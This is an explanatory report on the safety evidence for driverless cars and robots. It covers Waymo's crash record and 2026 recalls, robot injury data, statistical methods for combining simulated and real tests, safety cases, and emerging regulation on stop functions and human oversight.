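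The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating this average benefits the public, but it is easier than matching the always-attentive model driver that Waymo uses in simulation. The comparison also omits crashes that a Waymo car causes without being touched, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. For example, if a Waymo car stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, that crash isn't counted.

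None of these gaps comes close to explaining a 95% reduction. Even if the true human rate were half what Waymo calculates, its cars would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes.

A more important limit is that many failures don't end in a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians and got in the way of emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting in Austin in March. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is surely true, but the fraction doesn't show how close any incident came to injuring someone.

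### The June recall over construction zones

For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the car may drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two sets of events that led to Waymo's recall of 3,871 cars in June. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

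Testing could have included the Phoenix events, because the road works were planned in advance and simulating them requires little more than a ramp, some cones and a sign.

The Bay Area events would have been harder to find in testing. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car can pass separate tests of avoiding a hazard and staying out of a closed lane, and still choose wrongly when it has to do both at once. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) recalled that the trouble started near a merge of several lanes. A tester would have had to combine the merge, the cones and the traffic in one scene.

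Waymo suspended the affected driving on 19 May. Its new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may already be inside one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

### The freeway ban in November

The cars then entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

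By this time Waymo's testers knew about the situation. The new tests may have included too few layouts, or the simulated car may have handled scenes that the real one could not, which would be a missed failure. The June report doesn't describe the tests behind the new software, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, repairing the software after 13 known events didn't fix the whole class of situations.

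Another incident involved a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police slow a whole freeway by having a patrol car turn on its lights and zigzag across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to let a crew clear debris or an accident ahead. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass the officers and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it. No sign or road marking indicates a traffic break, but drivers who have never seen one work out that they should stay behind the police. Traffic breaks are routine in California, so a tester who knew of them could have scripted one with a single simulated patrol car.

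California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling their repeated entry into work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found the hazard remained despite the corrective actions already in place. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had been offered: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

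On 20 November Waymo announced a recall of 4,488 cars over the closed lanes. At the end of the month it still had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

Waymo had dealt with floods in the same way in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and wrongly decided to drive on. A simulated flood could have revealed this error, but only if the test counted driving into deep water as a failure or the simulator modelled what the water does to a car. Otherwise the simulated car would have crossed the water and passed the test. On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Such a restriction is a sound response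 because it doesn't rely on a new prediction about how the car will behave.

### Stopping for a police officer

Waymo's other November recall covered the same 4,488 cars and concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report of the NHTSA notice, reports that a car would stop when the officer signalled but might then enter the intersection without permission. The fault affected software from before a 17 September update, so Waymo had fixed it before filing the recall.

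The company had recalled cars for a similar fault in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and drove on before the lights went out. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had also stopped first. An officer or a bus is easy to include in a simulation, but all these cases would pass a test that ends once the car has stopped. The run has to continue until the officer waves the car on, and it should include long waits and moments when a truck hides the officer from view.

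An officer's raised hand is a human interruption, like pressing an emergency stop button, but unlike a factory robot's stop signal, it can't bypass the policy. The gesture stops the car only if the car's cameras and learned software recognise it, determine that it applies to this car and keep applying it until the officer cancels it. An officer who steps in front of a car that has misinterpreted the scene therefore depends on the same software to respond correctly to the gesture.

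Hogan also asks what a car should do if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer. A prankster who stops the car delays it and may hold up traffic, but one who waves it through a red light could cause it to hit someone. A car should therefore stop for almost anybody but need much better evidence before it follows a signal to go.

A digital message that closes a road to driverless cars would mean the cars don't have to recognize the closure themselves. This method suits planned road works better than a traffic break, which police may start within minutes.

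### Fewer crashes and repeated failures

Waymo's crash record and its recalls are compatible. Suppose a situation arises once every million miles, the car mishandles it every time, and one in 100 of those mistakes injures somebody. In 271 million miles, the car would make the mistake 271 times and injure people in about three crashes. Waymo's total of about 182 injury crashes would rise to 185, and its advantage over human drivers would still round to 82%. A system can therefore be much safer than people on average while failing every time in a class of situations that its tests left out or got wrong.

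The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers and other drivers get most of the benefit of fewer crashes. A car in a closed lane mainly endangers the people working there, so they have good reason to want separate evidence about construction zones.

Cars that run the same software also make the same mistakes. Seven Waymo cars entered the closed lanes on 18 May, whereas when one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next usually doesn't. Each car that meets the same scene may repeat the error until somebody intervenes, so a larger fleet puts more people at risk.

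Central control helps because it lets a company withdraw a whole fleet from a type of road within hours, which no authority could do with human drivers. Waymo did this a day after the May events, but in the autumn its nationwide pause came more than six weeks after the first incident in its recall documents, and only after the DMV had acted. Withdrawing a fleet works well against repeated failures if the company notices the pattern and is willing to lose the business, but it can't protect the first person endangered by a new kind of failure.

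### Injuries from industrial robots and humanoids

Records of robot injuries are much less complete than records of driverless car crashes. Under federal rules, American employers must tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours, and about a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. They don't have to report a bruise or a near miss, whereas a driverless car's operator has to report contact that causes only minor damage.

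Sanders, Şener and Chen, in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), searched OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, often with amputated fingers or fractures, and mobile robots for the other 23. The count includes only accidents that employers reported and that the researchers could recognise as involving a robot.

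For 2025 and 2026, much of what the public knows comes from lawsuits and videos. A technician sued Tesla and the robot maker FANUC, alleging that an industrial arm at Tesla's Fremont factory had knocked him unconscious while he was helping to take it apart. The accident happened in 2023, but the case didn't become widely known until September 2025.

In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure, which makes humanoid robots, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. He said a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance. In May 2025, a video circulated of a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashing its arms and legs while hanging from a stand, as people nearby backed away.

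These cases show that serious accidents with such machines are possible, but not how common they are. A lawsuit gives one side's account, and a video spreads because it is alarming. Companies also have little reason to publish their near misses. The record for driverless cars is missing some near misses too, since a proposal in Arizona to make operators report them failed, according to Maxwell. But passengers and other drivers film the cars, while a factory robot's mistakes usually happen on private property.

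Some injuries are missing from the record, and robot makers and their customers rarely publish how many hours their machines work near people. Researchers can calculate a rate for Waymo because it publishes its miles. If humanoids injured ten people in a year, the rate would be one injury per million hours if they had worked ten million hours near people, but one per 10,000 hours if they had worked 100,000. Accident reports also needn't record whether a robot was running a fixed program or a learned policy. Nobody can therefore conclude from public data that learned policies make robots more or less dangerous, that humanoids are safer than arms, or that testing in simulation has prevented injuries.

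## How test evidence becomes a safety claim and what the law requires

Before a robot has a service record, its developers must use test results to argue that it is safe enough to release. The simplest argument is that the robot has run for a long time and nothing has gone wrong.

### What a failure-free test proves

Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

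$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a warehouse robot makes 300 deliveries without dropping a box, its developers can be 95% confident that it drops fewer than about one in 100.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, developers need about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 1,000 robots running day and night for 125 days. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Even a robot whose dangerous failure rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million hours.

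This method has limits even for very large fleets. If Waymo's cars had driven their 271 million miles without a death, this would have shown only that their death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the American average.

A software update may restart the count of hours, because the earlier hours were run on a different version. If a company updates its policy every month, 1,000 robots collect 720,000 hours per version, enough to show a rate below about four per million hours. Reaching one per million within the month would take about 4,200 robots. The hours of an independent stop circuit can still count after an update that changes only the policy.

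The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Trials in warehouses with smooth floors provide little evidence about a warehouse with ramps, however many robots and hours they include.

### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Simulated trials are cheap but biased, and real ones are accurate but scarce. Developers can combine them by running the same trials in both, measuring how wrong the simulator is, and correcting a much larger set of simulated results by that amount. Statisticians call this the method of control variates, and a closely related method goes by the name of prediction-powered inference. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use this estimator:

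$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i-\beta G_i\right)$$

Here $F_i$ is the result of real trial $i$, $G_i$ is the simulated result of the same trial, and $G'_j$ are the results of $k$ additional simulated trials. The weight given to the simulator is $\beta$, which equals 1 in the basic form of prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 90 of 100 real deliveries. The developers recreate these deliveries in the simulator, and the simulated robot completes 94. It fails in six of the ten deliveries in which the real robot failed, and in no others. The developers then simulate 10,000 more deliveries from the same mix of conditions, and the robot completes 91% of them. With $\beta = 1$, the estimated success rate is

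$$0.91 + (0.90 - 0.94) = 0.87$$

The simulator's result was four percentage points too high on the paired deliveries, so the developers subtract four points from its result on the larger set. The corrected estimate is lower than the 90% they observed because the larger set suggests that the 100 real deliveries were slightly easier than usual. The standard error falls from 3 percentage points to 2, which would take about 230 real deliveries to achieve without the simulator.

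The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the simulated and real results of individual trials. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F)$$

If simulated trials are plentiful, $n$ real trials are therefore worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$:

| Trial-by-trial correlation | What 100 real trials are worth |
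|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The correlation in this formula measures whether one policy fails in the same trials in the simulator as in reality. Most paired studies of robot arms report a different correlation, which compares the average scores of several policies. In the earlier example of a robot that drops its load on dusty floors in simulation and on ramps in reality, both success rates are 90%, but the trial-by-trial correlation is −0.11, so the simulator would make 100 real trials as informative as 101. A developer who put a correlation of 0.9 between policies into the formula would claim more than five times as much evidence as the tests had produced.

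### What the methods have saved

Luo, Yang and colleagues achieved their largest reduction in real-world testing with recordings of driving. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections from 138 real drives, simulated copies of those drives, and 781 further simulated drives. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. Their simulator reconstructs recorded drives, which helps explain why the correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9.

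The method worked less well on a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. The simulated and real errors had a correlation of 0.07, so the simulator barely reduced the number of real runs needed. Training a network to convert simulated results into real ones raised the correlation to about 0.62. But the training used up a quarter of the 200 real runs, so the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%.

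Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms that pick up objects, mostly toy food. They drew 60 paired trials at a time from a set of about 120 objects and simulated hundreds more. Their method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% when the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and by over 20% when it was 0.59. In a third test, with a correlation of −0.05, there was no reduction.

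The variance formula gives a saving of nearly 50% at a correlation of 0.72. Badithela and colleagues saved less, partly because their confidence intervals are valid for small samples, while the usual ones for control variates are only approximate. Their caution seems justified, because when they tested the approximate intervals on a problem with a known answer, the intervals could miss that answer more often as the number of simulated runs grew. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction in a benchmark for delicate manipulation. It allots about 90% of the permitted error to the correction and 10% to the simulated average, because real trials are scarcer than simulated ones.

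Exact pairs are often hard to get, because someone has to measure the position of every object and reproduce it. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network to predict a trial's result from its starting scene, using simulations or tests of older versions. For a driving policy moving from the United States to Germany, this reduced the variance by 15% to 20%, so 100 tests gave as precise an estimate as about 118 to 125 would have without it. The largest reduction was 38.4%, but that experiment used a detailed simulation in place of real tests. The variance also fell in a smaller test with a real robot arm stacking blocks.

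Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators only to decide how to bet on real results. For every candidate value $\mu$ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against that value. After real result $y_t$, the gambler's wealth is

$$M_t(\mu) = M_{t-1}(\mu)\left[1+\lambda_t(\mu)\,(y_t-\mu)\right]$$

A collection of simulators sets the stake $\lambda_t$, and those that have best predicted the real results so far have the most influence. If $\mu$ is the true average, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method discards every value of $\mu$ for which the wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. Inaccurate simulators lead to worse bets, which make the interval wider but not invalid. Testers may look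 at the interval after every trial and stop when it is narrow enough.

Chen and Weng's intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those of the methods they compared. The advantage fell to about 32% with at most 30 real trials, and to 10% with at most ten. Several of the tests replayed old robot data and used made-up distributions instead of robot simulators.

### Why rare failures still need real trials

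All of these methods estimate averages. If the warehouse robot drops its load on someone once in 10,000 deliveries, there is a 99% chance that 100 real deliveries contain no such accident. If the simulator predicts no failure in those deliveries either, the correction is zero, and the final estimate is just the simulator's own accident rate. A careless calculation would make this rate look very precise, because the simulated and real results agreed every time.

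The betting method has the same limit. Let $y_t$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that $\mu$ is a candidate failure rate. After a trial without a failure, the gambler's wealth can grow by a factor of at most $1/(1-\mu)$, because a larger stake would leave the gambler in debt if a failure came. After $n$ such trials, the wealth has grown by a factor of at most $(1-\mu)^{-n}$, which reaches 20 when $(1-\mu)^n = 0.05$. This is the 3/n rule, and better simulators can't improve on it.

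Paired trials don't avoid the problem. The real failure rate can't exceed the sum of two rates:

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure and simulated pass})$$

Developers can measure the first term on the right as precisely as they like by running more simulations. The second term is the rate of missed failures. If $n$ paired trials contain no missed failures, they show only that this rate is below about $3/n$. It therefore takes about 3 million real deliveries to show that the rate is below one missed failure per million deliveries.

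*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns against confusing confidence in an estimate of real performance with the probability that simulated and real tests give the same verdict. Luo, Yang and colleagues write that their method doesn't cover measuring rare extremes or testing known failures, which they consider critical parts of validation.

Developers can get a stronger result by assuming, for example, that the simulator's error never exceeds a certain size. This may be reasonable for how a cart brakes on a measured floor but much less so for how people behave. The result is only as reliable as the assumption, so anyone assessing the robot needs to know what was assumed.

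### A safety case for the warehouse robot

A safety case puts such assumptions in writing. It consists of claims, arguments for them, and evidence. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe when it carries boxes at up to 1.8 metres per second in one particular warehouse, where trained adults work on foot. The developers could support this with narrower claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
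|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches someone standing or walking in front of it. | A scanner and relays stop the motors whatever the policy does, and the stopping distance allows for the worst floor. | A level d rating, and braking tests on the dustiest aisle with the heaviest load. |
| A supervisor can stop the robot from anywhere in the warehouse. | Supervisors carry a wireless stop, and losing the signal also stops the robot. | Timed tests in every aisle. |
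| The robot drops a load in fewer than one in 10,000 deliveries. | The simulated robot rarely drops a load, and the simulator predicts the real robot. | A million simulated deliveries and 300 real ones. |
| The company will notice if any of this stops being true. | Robots record drops, near misses and hard braking, and engineers review the records. | A monitoring plan and its results so far. |

The claim about dropped loads has the weakest support. Suppose the simulated robot drops 20 loads in a million deliveries, or one in 50,000, and the developers repeat 300 of its successful deliveries on the real robot without a drop. These real trials show only that fewer than one in 100 simulated successes would be a drop on the real robot, and that limit is 100 times the rate in the claim.

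The developers could make 30,000 real deliveries instead, which would take ten robots 15 shifts if each robot made 200 deliveries per shift. They could also weaken the claim, or put a rail around the load so that a box can't fall on anyone. The rail is probably the best choice because it still works if the simulator is wrong.

The safety case should also treat "the simulator is valid" as a claim that needs its own evidence rather than a background assumption. That claim has to state the conditions it covers, the highest acceptable rate of missed failures, and the changes that would require new tests, such as a retrained policy or a resurfaced floor. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, recommend making the gap between simulation and reality part of the safety argument, though they offer this as a research direction rather than a finished example.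 They also separate formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical results, which is useful in practice because a proof about a safety filter, a bound from 300 deliveries and a successful demonstration support very different claims.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Philip Koopman as its principal author, is the best-known standard for safety cases for autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles. It lists hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a simulator or number of test miles. Once the product is in service, the developer must track indicators of whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. For the warehouse robot, one indicator could be how often it brakes less strongly than the simulator predicts.

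This flexibility suits new technology, but it relies heavily on the assessor's judgment. A safety case can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, a year after contractors had completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

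A safety case is harder to write for a robot that accepts almost any instruction. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of a kitchen-cleaning robot that must know not to mix bleach with ammonia. They consider it infeasible to list all such rules. They argue that developers have to design for safety at every stage, from collecting the training data to evaluating the finished robot, because it can't simply be added at the end. A warehouse owner can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what the robot is allowed to do.

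### Why a neural network doesn't get a performance level easily

Performance levels, which limit dangerous failures per hour, suit relays because manufacturers can measure how fast they wear out. For conventional software, the standard relies on a development process in which engineers start from a specification and reviewers trace each requirement to the code and the tests.

Neither method works well for a neural network. A network doesn't wear out, and it normally gives the same answer to the same image. If it misses a worker in a grey jacket in front of a grey shelf, it will miss that worker every time the scene recurs. Its failures per hour therefore depend on how often such scenes occur in the warehouse. If the scene occurs once a year in one warehouse and three times a day in another, the same network fails about 1,000 times as often in the second.

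Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like in pixels, so reviewers have little to trace. Developers could instead measure the failure rate directly, but level d would require 3 million representative hours without a dangerous miss, and possibly another 3 million after retraining.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 addresses this gap in three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI in two ways. One is how much safety depends on it. At one extreme, a network decides when the robot stops, and at the other, it is so well separated that it can't affect the safety function. The other is how well existing methods can demonstrate its safety:

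- **Class I:** Engineers can apply existing functional safety standards, for example because the model is small enough to analyse fully.
- **Class II:** The existing standards aren't enough, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- **Class III:** No known set of methods is enough.

For Class II, developers state which properties the model needs, such as reliable detection in poor light, and choose methods to achieve and check each one. They can also add conventional monitors that take over when the model fails. In the warehouse, the camera's neural network could slow the robot early for a crouching worker, while the level d scanner still triggered the final stop. This sensibly reduces reliance on the network, but it doesn't give the network a performance level, and the worker whom the scanner can't detect still depends on the camera.

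### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Laws on robots mostly require a way to stop the machine and leave the choice of test methods to the manufacturer:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Simulation evidence | Stop function |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not required | Required, with few exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applicable, and no longer directly applicable to machinery | Not required | Required for high-risk systems |
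| UN regulation on automated driving | Not binding before 2027 | Must be credible if the manufacturer relies on it | Must reach a minimal risk condition |
| US federal rules | In force | Not required | No specific requirement for driving software |
| California rules for driverless cars | In force | Tests required, but not simulation specifically | Required |
| China's humanoid standards | Proposals open for comment | Not among the listed subjects | Not listed separately |

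**European Union.** The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and covers most industrial robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*. The regulation requires an emergency stop unless one wouldn't reduce the risk. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines also need a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely or move them to a safe position. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement.

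An independent body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. It is unclear whether this includes a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. The manufacturer must also document its testing and validation where sensor data control safety-related operations, but may choose between simulated and physical tests.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This wording suits humanoids better than a rule that only requires cutting the power. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the system too much.

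But Article 14 won't apply directly to a factory robot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The requirements for machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to transfer the AI Act's high-risk requirements there through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under an existing law. These requirements include human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

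Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the Commission has until August 2028 to do this. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would show the driver why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, until the new rules are in place, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. But Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

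They are right, though the gap is narrower than their example suggests. From January, the Machinery Regulation will require certain self-evolving or autonomous machines to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But those records are for the authorities, so the driver and the safety representative may still not see them.

The UN regulation on automated driving went to WP.29, the UN's vehicle forum, in June 2026. A new UN regulation takes at least six months after adoption to enter into force, so this one can't bind manufacturers before 2027. It will then apply only in countries that accept it. The United States and China don't belong to the agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals, and would instead have to write a parallel set of global rules into their own law.

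The regulation combines a safety case, an audit of the company, physical tests and monitoring in service. A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show that its tools are credible by documenting the data and models behind them, checking that the software calculates correctly, comparing simulated with physical results, and describing the remaining uncertainty and the conditions in which the tools are valid. The EU's 2022 rules for fully driverless vehicles already include a similar assessment.

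Of these rules, this assessment comes closest to addressing missed failures. But comparing selected runs can still leave them out, particularly if the manufacturer chooses runs in which the simulated car had trouble. An assessor should also ask for physical repeats of scenarios that the simulated car passed.

**United States.** Federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and don't require a simulated or physical test of driving software. NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. OSHA has no specific standard for workplace robots. It applies general rules on guarding machines, locking off energy sources and protecting workers from recognised hazards. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary.

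California requires a permit for driverless cars. To deploy them, a company has to certify that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads, but the company chooses the test methods. The cars must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, and the company must maintain a communication link with them. Rules the state's DMV proposed in 2025 would also require a safety case.

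Since July 2026, state law has also let emergency officials send a company a digital message that closes an area to its cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.5 kilometres in that time.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, with comments due by 9 December. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data recording and ethics. The listed subjects don't include simulation evidence or an emergency stop, though the mechanical safety standard could include a rule on stopping. The one-touch control in the ethics proposal would turn off the robot's emotional mode but wouldn't stop its arms or legs.
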